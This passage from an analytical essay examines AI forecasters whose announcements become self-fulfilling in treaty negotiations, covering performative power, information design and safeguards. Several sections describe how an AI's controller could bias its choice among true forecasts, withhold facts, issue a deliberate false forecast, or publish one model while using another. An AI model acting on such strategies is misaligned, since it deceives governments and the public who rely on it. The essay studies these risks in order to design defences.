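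Those scores no longer describe the best systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection extends a straight line through past scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) says the gap has narrowed but not closed, although the two studies it cites for this are from 2025.

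Tournament results from 2026 suggest that the gap between AI and human forecasters is now small. In May, general-purpose models were approaching the combined forecast of users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, but were still well behind the platform's professional forecasters. Systems built specially for forecasting do better. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, the same AI was 40th, so a single tournament is weak evidence of which forecaster is best.

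Live tournaments are more informative than tests on past events, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of those events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence that telling a model to forget the outcomes does not have the same effect as leaving them out of its training data.

The evidence that AI can beat prediction markets is weaker. Preseen claims that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if this is true, the profit could have come from betting on hundreds of neglected questions a week, which no human trader has time to do. It would not show that the AI could beat the market price on a closely watched question, such as whether two rivals will sign a treaty.

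None of these results tests the kind of forecast a treaty would need. A tournament forecast of an election usually has little effect on the election, whereas governments would act on a trusted forecast of restraint. The AI would have to predict how they would react to its announcement, and it would have no track record of making such predictions.

Treaties are also too rare for a record to build up quickly. Suppose an AI gives each of ten arms agreements an 80 per cent chance of success, and eight succeed. Even if the true chance were only 60 per cent each time, eight or more would succeed about 17 per cent of the time, so the AI could look very well calibrated by luck. In the restraint game, a state should restrain at 80 per cent and race at 60, so even ten treaties would leave considerable doubt about whether to act on the AI's next forecast.

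There is little evidence on how far different AIs agree about geopolitics. In the summer of 2026, Preseen's forecaster gave a 2.2 per cent chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. A system from FutureSearch, another start-up, gave it 1 per cent. These answers are close, but it is easy to agree that something is very unlikely. If one government's AI put the chance of restraint at 60 per cent and its rival's put it at 75, the two governments would draw opposite conclusions.

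Agreement between AIs can also be less reassuring than it looks. Specialised forecasters usually run on a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, so two companies' systems may share the same errors.

### Separate advisers with shared epistemics

Rival governments might not need to use the same AI. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every government consulting trusted AI advisers with "shared epistemics", a common foundation that lets different advisers and people trust one another's reasoning. If a race to build ever more capable AI were too dangerous, each government's adviser would say so and could expect the others to reach the same conclusion. Goldhaber thinks such advisers could also recommend hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement.

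Having each government consult its own AI would be most useful for questions of fact, such as how much an uncontrolled AI would harm the country that built it. China could learn the answer from a Chinese system and the United States from an American one.

Goldhaber's further claim that shared strategic advice "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game" is too strong. In a prisoner's dilemma, two excellent advisers would both recommend racing. In the restraint game, the governments could not work out which equilibrium to expect through good reasoning alone. They would still need one published forecast, or some other focal point, and common knowledge that both relied on it.

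He himself gives several reasons for doubt. Advisers might flatter their users, and it might be too hard to check whether their advice was wise. Many groups would claim their AI was truthful, and governments might not be able to tell which claims were true. AI companies would also have a strong incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks.

Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, because trust would disappear as soon as someone wrote the answer in advance. This is a problem for any forecaster that chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts. An AI instructed to announce mutual restraint whenever it could come true would be promoting a policy, even if its forecasts were accurate. Governments could reasonably accept this if they had written the instruction together, but they would have much less reason to accept it if a company had written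 it.

### Why a government might refuse a foreign company's model

A Chinese official considering an American company's forecaster would have to ask who could change its answers. The company must obey American law, and the American government might secretly pressure it. Even if Chinese experts had thoroughly tested one version of the model, they would need proof that the published forecast came from that version. A record of accurate forecasts would not prove the model neutral, since a biased forecast also comes true if it is self-fulfilling. American officials would have the same concerns about a Chinese model.

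The questions a government asks could reveal secrets. A government that asked how its rival would react to a particular deployment would be telling the company running the forecaster, and perhaps that company's government, what it was considering. If it withheld secret information to avoid this, it would get a less accurate answer and have another reason to rely on its own analysts.

A forecast about AI regulation would involve a further conflict of interest. If a company's model predicted that a slowdown agreement would fail, and governments abandoned the agreement as a result, the company could keep selling more powerful systems. Even if the company never intended this, a rival government could not easily tell whether the forecast was honest.

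Bias might also be unintentional. A model trained mainly on English-language sources could misread signals from Beijing, and one trained mainly on Chinese sources could misread Washington. Each government would probably notice mistakes about itself sooner than mistakes about its rival, so both might conclude that the forecaster was biased against them.

The Law of the Sea talks show that governments can accept a model built in another country. But the delegates who accepted MIT's model were deciding how to divide the profits of an industry that did not yet exist, and they could vary the model's assumptions as they liked. In later seabed talks, several parties brought their own models, which suggests that governments may prefer to do their own calculations even when no one's security is at stake.

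A jointly funded institute like IIASA would answer some of these objections. Each government could send researchers, help choose the test questions and check what the model had learned about its own country. The institute could start with forecasts that both sides could soon verify, such as how quickly each would expand its data centres, before predicting restraint. But this would take time. Eleven years passed between the start of work on RAINS and the Oslo protocol, and sulphur emissions are much easier to measure than a government's intentions.

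## The power of whoever controls the forecaster, and how to limit it

Suppose two states both want a treaty but have two drafts of it. Version 1 is better for State A and Version 2 is better for State B. If they back different versions, they reach no agreement and neither gets anything.

| | State B backs Version 1 | State B backs Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State A backs Version 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
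| **State A backs Version 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose also that a company in State A controls the forecaster and wants State A to do well. The company has the AI announce that the states will adopt Version 1. State B now expects State A to back Version 1, so it does the same, because 2 is better than nothing. The forecast is correct, and State A gets 3 instead of the 2 it would have got if the AI had announced Version 2.

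### Why accuracy checks miss this bias

Comparing this forecast with the outcome would reveal no error, and a neutral forecaster that chose between the versions by tossing a coin would have the same perfect record.

Testing the AI on other questions doesn't reveal bias either. Suppose it had forecast 10,000 earthquakes, storms and harvests better than any rival. Its forecasts could not influence those events, so each event had only one right probability, given what the AI knew. A biased AI and a neutral AI with the same knowledge would have announced the same 10,000 probabilities. They would differ only on questions where more than one forecast would come true if announced, and both would be right on those questions too.

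Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in machine learning, where developers can confirm that a model suits the conditions it creates, but must compare it with every alternative to show that it is the best possible. To find out whether Version 2 would also have succeeded, an auditor would likewise need evidence about an announcement that nobody made.

The auditor might detect the bias by looking at who gained from a long series of treaties. If ten such choices all favoured State A, the auditor should be suspicious, because a fair coin would produce that result with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. But a controller that settled for seven out of ten would be hard to catch, because a fair coin would favour State A at least that often about 17 per cent of the time. Real treaties are also rarely this symmetrical, and the controller could usually justify its choice on other grounds.

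### Measuring the controller's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour through its choice of algorithm. Let *U* be the set of people or states that use a forecaster, and let *F* be the set of forecasts that its controller could choose. For each user *u*, let *z*(*u*) be what it does now and *z_f*(*u*) what it would do after forecast *f*. Performative power is then

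*P* = sup (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here "dist" measures how different the two actions are, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all users. The result is the average change in behaviour that one forecast would cause. "Sup" takes the largest such average among the forecasts in *F*.

In the hundred-state treaty, a state counts as 1 if it joins and 0 if it does not. If the AI changed its forecast from 20 members to 90, the 70 conditional states would each change from 0 to 1 and the other 30 would not change. The average change is 70/100, so the controller's performative power is 0.7. The controller can use all of this power without making a false forecast.

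That figure assumes that every conditional state believes the AI. The table shows what happens if some ignore it and still expect 20 members.

| Conditional states that believe the AI | Highest correct forecast | Power using only correct forecasts | Power if false forecasts are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 39 | 20 | 0 | 0.39 |

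If 39 states believed the forecaster, the controller could draw them in with a false forecast of 90 members, but the treaty would then have only 59, one fewer than they needed.

A controller that could rescue a treaty and one that could wreck it can both score 0.7, so the score does not show whether a controller would use its power to help or to harm. Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing the measure of distance to suit the question, so an investigator worried about harm could count lost welfare instead of changed behaviour.

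Investigators can sometimes estimate performative power by experiment. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives an example for Google's search engine. Online experiments found that consistently ranking a site lower could distort up to 66 per cent of the traffic it would get in first position. Suppose the average effect over the top two positions is a fifth smaller, 80 per cent of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70 per cent of this arrives while the site is in one of those positions. Google could then influence about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). In a case about this kind of power, the General Court of the European Union found that Google had used its rankings to favour its own shopping service over competitors.

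The same method would badly underestimate a forecaster's power over a treaty. It measures the effect on individuals and scales it up, which works for web searches because one person's clicks barely affect another's. But if an experimenter showed one conditional state a forecast of 90, and that state knew the others had seen a forecast of 20, it would stay out. The experiment would measure no effect, although the same forecast would move 70 states if they all saw it.

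### Why a state might keep following a biased forecaster

State B has reason to act on the forecast even if it knows the AI is biased. As long as State A will follow the forecast and back Version 1, State B gets 2 by backing Version 1 too and nothing by backing Version 2.

State B may resent a biased forecaster but still want to keep it, because it may be better off than with no forecaster. Without one, the game has an equilibrium in which each state backs its preferred version 60 per cent of the time and the other version 40 per cent. The states then agree only 48 per cent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average.

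State B would do better still if both states switched to a neutral forecaster that chose each version half the time. The table shows the average payoffs if each state follows the forecaster it uses.

| | State B keeps the biased AI | State B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the biased AI** | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| **State A switches** | 1.5, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Choosing a forecaster is itself a coordination game. If State B switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, because the two forecasters then agree only half of the time. State B should switch only if it thinks the chance that State A will also switch is above 40 per cent. State A should switch only if it thinks the chance that State B will switch is above 60 per cent, and it would prefer that neither did.

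State B could improve its position by leaving first and publicly. If its parliament passed a law that bound its negotiators to the neutral forecaster, State A would get 2.5 by following and 1.5 by staying behind. But State A could pass the opposite law, and if both states did this at the same time, State A would be stuck with 1.5 and State B with 1.

It is even harder for many states to leave together. If a biased AI kept announcing a treaty of 20 members, a new forecaster could correctly announce a larger one only if at least 40 of the 70 conditional states believed it.

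Alternatives also protect users less here than in an ordinary market. In Hardt and colleagues' model of a monopoly, the company's power depends on how much more users value its service than their best alternative, which each user can switch to alone. Having no forecaster is worth 1.2 to State B, only 0.8 less than having the biased one, but State B gets the 1.2 only if State A gives up the forecaster too. If State B alone rejects a forecast of Version 1, it loses the full 2.

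Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* about people whom banks, employers and public services judge by algorithm. These people may lose a lot by leaving, or have nowhere else to go, although institutions often argue that dissatisfied users are free to leave.

### What limits this power

However strongly the controller favours State A, it cannot use a correct forecast to make State B disarm alone in the restraint game, because a correct forecast must describe an equilibrium.

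Some equilibria may still be very unfair. Suppose the states could divide a total of 5 however they liked. In theory, a forecast that State A would get 4.9 and State B 0.1 could come true, since 0.1 is better than nothing. But Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal found that people are less willing to follow unequal recommendations, and a government's voters may prefer no treaty to a humiliating one. Suppose State B would certainly accept 2, but would accept 1 with a probability of only 50 per cent and 0.5 with a probability of 25 per cent. State A would then get an average of 3, 2 and about 1.1 respectively. A controller that favours State A therefore does best by being only moderately unfair, which also makes its bias harder to notice.

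A rival announcement can also weaken a forecast, because a focal point has to stand out. Suppose an hour after the AI forecasts Version 1, State B's president says on television that her country will sign only Version 2. State A should now stick to Version 1 only if it thinks the chance that she will back down is more than 40 per cent. State B can use this tactic to defend itself against a biased controller, but a government that wanted more for itself could also use it against a fair one.

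### Choosing which facts to publish

A controller that decides which facts the AI publishes can change which outcomes could come true, as well as choose among the existing ones. Information design is the branch of economics that studies this power. *Information Design: A Unified Perspective* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes the field's central question as what someone can achieve by choosing what the players of a game learn, without changing their payoffs.

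For example, suppose the harm *d* that a new weapon does to the state that builds it is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and only the AI knows which. If *d* is 3, each state should show restraint, whatever the other does. If *d* is 0, the states are in the original restraint game. Suppose also that the two governments are so suspicious of each other that they race whenever mutual racing is an equilibrium.

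| What the AI publishes | If the harm is 3 | If the harm is 0 | How often both restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true harm | Both restrain | Both race | 50% |
| A warning whenever the harm is 3, and in just under half of the cases when it is 0 | Both restrain | Both restrain if warned | Almost 75% |
| Nothing | Both race | Both race | Never |

The warning in the second row works because slightly more than two-thirds of warnings are about a weapon that is dangerous. The average harm after a warning is therefore just above 2, which is enough to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The governments would still have good reason to show restraint even if they knew exactly how the AI decides when to warn them.

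Such a warning need not be false. The AI could announce that there is about a 67 per cent chance that the weapon is dangerous, and over many such announcements the weapon would be dangerous about 67 per cent of the time. A check of whether events happened as often as the AI predicted would find nothing wrong, even though the AI knew the answer every time and hid it.

A controller that wanted an arms race could stop the AI from publishing the real harm. The governments would then estimate the harm at 1.5. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at that level, so a forecast of an arms race could come true even when the real harm was 3. If the AI had published the real harm, that forecast would have failed.

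Economists have studied similar devices in models of crises. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, Goldstein and Huang (2016) consider a policymaker who commits in advance to abandoning a regime whenever it is too weak. If the policymaker keeps the regime, people learn that it is not too weak and are less inclined to attack it. In *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design*, Inostroza and Pavan assume, as in the example above, that the players will coordinate on whatever the designer likes least. They find that the designer's best policy leads all the players to take the same action without telling them everything about the underlying facts.

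The controller may have even more power if it can send each government a different message. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each user. A rule that all parties must receive the same text at the same time would remove this option.

### Questions, timing and early access

Whoever sets the questions can influence the outcome without changing any of the answers. A controller that disliked the hundred-state treaty could never ask the AI about it, and if the conditional states had no other reason to expect the treaty to grow, it would stay at 20 members. In a negotiation with several drafts, the controller could ask only about the draft it preferred, leaving the others without a public forecast.

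Timing matters too. A forecast that appears the night before a signing ceremony leaves State B's president no time to make a rival announcement.

Early access to the forecast could also be very valuable. Suppose a conditional state learned a day ahead that the AI would forecast 90 members. It could offer to sign in return for trade concessions while the treaty's sponsors still thought the treaty was failing. Once the forecast was published, the sponsors would no longer need to make concessions to get its signature.

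A controller might defend unequal access as efficient. In another version of Babichenko's model of rivals pulling a quantity in opposite directions, one player's penalty for effort is four times the other's. A planner divides a fixed amount of signal precision between them to minimise their total loss. The best division gives all of it to the player with the lower penalty. The other player, whom Babichenko describes as starved of information, then wastes less effort on resisting, and even its own loss falls. But the quantity also moves towards the favoured player's target, and few governments would agree to go without information on these terms.

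### Spending trust on a false forecast

A controller can also have the AI lie, but this works only while people believe the AI. Suppose two states play the restraint game every year, and each gets 4 a year because both trust the AI's forecast of restraint. One year, unknown to State B, State A could get 5 by racing against a restrained rival. The controller has the AI forecast restraint as usual, State B restrains, and State A races. State A gains 1 that year, but State B never trusts the AI again, so both states race every year afterward and State A gets 2 a year instead of 4.

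This deception benefits State A only if the game is likely to end soon. If each year the chance that the states will play again the next year is more than one-third, State A loses more than it gains. But if a lead in the new weapon were worth 20, State A would gain 16 from the deception, and would come out ahead unless the chance of playing again was above 89 per cent. An AI that has been honest about small matters for years may therefore still be unsafe to rely on when a single deception could decide the contest.

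### Publishing one model and using another

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study a form of deception that can last longer. An institution tells the public about one model but makes its decisions with another, so people adapt to the model they were told about. Their examples include an airline that advertises one price on a comparison site and charges a different one on its own website.

In the simplest case, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay their loans. Repayment depends partly on a feature of the applicant and partly on how applicants react to the model the bank publishes. Suppose the feature's own effect is 0.2 and the largest effect of the published model is 0.1. If the bank publishes the model it uses, its average squared error is at least 0.20. If it publishes a different model, it can reduce the error to 0.16. The published model then gives the feature more than three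 times the weight that the bank actually uses, which makes applicants easier to predict.

The bank might limit the deception for fear of losing customers. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues represent this fear as a penalty that grows with the gap between the two models. In their simulations, a larger penalty brought the models closer together, but they conclude that this does not protect users well enough and that regulation is needed. They also prove that an institution's gain from deception, compared with the best it could do honestly, is at most a fixed multiple of the average gap between the two models' outputs. An outside inspector who enforced a small gap would therefore also keep the gain small. These results rest on mathematics and simulations, and even in the test with real credit data, a formula determined how applicants reacted.

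A forecaster's controller could similarly misreport the rule for choosing among forecasts. It could tell the two states that a fair coin decides between Version 1 and Version 2, but use a coin that nearly always favours State A. State B would then accept as bad luck a result it would have contested if it had known the real rule.

### Safeguards

The table compares six ways to limit the controller's power. Governments have tried some of them with the models they used in treaty talks, but nobody has tried any of them with an AI that selects among self-fulfilling forecasts.

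| Safeguard | What it removes | What it can cost in coordination | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | One side's ability to choose the forecast alone | There may be no forecast if the owners veto each other's choices | Tried with the RAINS acid rain model |
| A selection rule agreed in advance | Choice made case by case | The rule may pick the worse equilibrium | Proposed |
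| Publishing every self-fulfilling forecast | Hidden choice among them | There is no focal point until politicians supply one | Proposed |
| Several independent forecasters | Dependence on one controller | The parties may follow different forecasts | Tried in tournaments and seabed mining talks |
| Reproducible runs | Swapped models and selective publication | Some governments may know the answer early | Tried with RAINS, proposed for AI forecasters |
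| Secure hardware | Tampering and leaks | One side's doubts about the hardware can undermine both sides' confidence | Proposed |

The institute behind RAINS had funders on both sides of the Iron Curtain, but its staff calculated costs and did not choose between equilibria. Joint owners of a forecaster would have to make that choice. If State A and State B both had to approve each forecast, State A could veto Version 2 and State B could veto Version 1. They would then be back to guessing, which gives each of them 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that even the biased forecaster gave State B.

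They could avoid this deadlock by agreeing in advance to toss a coin in public, which would give each of them 2.5 on average. Agreeing on such a rule would be easiest before either state knew which treaties it would apply to. For the hundred-state treaty, the parties might instead tell the AI to announce the largest membership that would come true and leave no member worse off. A coin would be a poor rule there, since half the time it would choose a treaty of 20 members that nobody prefers.

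Heitzig warns that any rule an AI uses to choose among forecasts is "a lever it could learn to pull", so he wants people to fix the rule beforehand. Set-valued and counterfactual forecasts go further by removing the choice of a single self-fulfilling number, but both can leave a treaty with its worse outcome. Heitzig's own rule still leaves people to decide one thing, the form the answer may take. In his founder example, the AI would give a scattered set of numbers if any set were allowed, and a continuous range if only ranges were.

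A rule that aims for good outcomes also brings values into forecasting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a dispute between people who welcome the influence of predictions and people who want to counteract it. It reports Khosrowi's view that neither side is right, because letting values shape a model can destroy its credibility, while cancelling out its influence gives up possible benefits. A treaty could reduce this problem by putting the values in an agreed public rule instead of in the AI's training. One body would estimate how states would react to each possible forecast, and another would apply the rule to those estimates.

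The AI could also publish every forecast that would come true if announced and let politicians choose one. For the hundred-state treaty, it would report that 20 and 90 members are both possible. If the states voted for 90 in public, the vote could become the focal point, and everybody would know who had made the choice. A list of forecasts is also easier to check than a single one. If the AI left out an equilibrium, another group with its own estimate of how states would react could point it out, although nobody could test that estimate against what happened until somebody announced the missing forecast.

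The method adds less in the restraint game, where both governments already know that restraint and racing are possible. They would still have to convince each other of their intentions, and a government that planned to cheat could make a joint statement as easily as an honest one. With Versions 1 and 2, a vote would be tied.

According to *Performative Prediction*, Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. In Hardt and colleagues' model, competition between just two companies reduces each one's performative power to zero if users see their services as perfect substitutes. But each user in that model can choose whichever company serves them better, without needing to match anyone else. If State A followed a forecaster that announced Version 1 and State B followed one that announced Version 2, neither forecaster could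 impose its choice, but the states would have no treaty.

The parties can keep most of the benefit by combining the forecasts into one published answer. They should use the middle forecast, not the average. If three forecasters announce 20, 90 and 90 members, the middle forecast is 90, which would come true. The average, about 67, would be wrong because publishing it would bring in 90 states. Combining forecasts also limits what one controller can do. Suppose three forecasters choose between Version 1 and Version 2 by majority. One always chooses Version 1, and the other two each toss a coin. Version 1 then wins 75 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent with the biased forecaster alone. With five forecasters, one of them biased, it wins 69 per cent of the time. This protection would disappear if the forecasters colluded or if one company owned most of them. Hardt and colleagues note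 that colluding companies regain the power of a monopoly.

If the controller released the model, the question, the data and the random numbers behind a forecast, any government could repeat the calculation. This would stop the controller from swapping one model for another, or from running the model twenty times and publishing the answer it liked. Governments could already run their own copies of RAINS, the air pollution model used in European treaty negotiations. Repeating a run would not reveal a bias that the controller had trained into the model, because every copy would give the same biased answer.

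Governments could also exploit a model that they could run themselves. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital patient who exaggerates her symptoms because she knows that high-risk patients get extra care. State B could similarly run the model on thousands of versions of its own data and submit the one that led to a forecast of Version 2. The parties could make this harder by closing submissions before drawing the random numbers in public. They would still have to leave out any secrets they were unwilling to publish, which would make the forecast less accurate.

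Secure hardware might let them include such secrets. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes neutral AI mediators that would hear confidential information from each side without passing it on. Special hardware could eventually prove that the right program was running. Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not yet exist, and that nobody can yet build an adjudicator whose neutrality can be verified to the required standard. One of the first projects it suggests is to find out whether two parties in a room with a computer could establish exactly what code the computer is running.

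Doubts about the hardware could do as much damage as a real flaw. If State A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that State B distrusts the chips and will race, State A will race too, even if the chips are sound.

Safeguards that satisfy the forecaster's owners may not protect anyone else. Two great powers that jointly owned a forecaster could agree to announce whichever outcome suited them both at the expense of the other 98 states. Forethought warns that better tools for coordination could help companies collude or a small group plot a coup. It also proposes a tool that would forecast the likely equilibria of charters and treaties, and expects it to be harmful if only a few people can use it, since they could exploit the weaknesses it finds. Giving all 100 states a share in the forecaster would make a deal between two of them harder, but requiring unanimous approval would then be unworkable.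 If each state had a 99 per cent chance of approving a forecast, independently of the others, all 100 would approve it only 37 per cent of the time. The owners would need some form of majority vote, and a minority would have to accept forecasts it had voted against.
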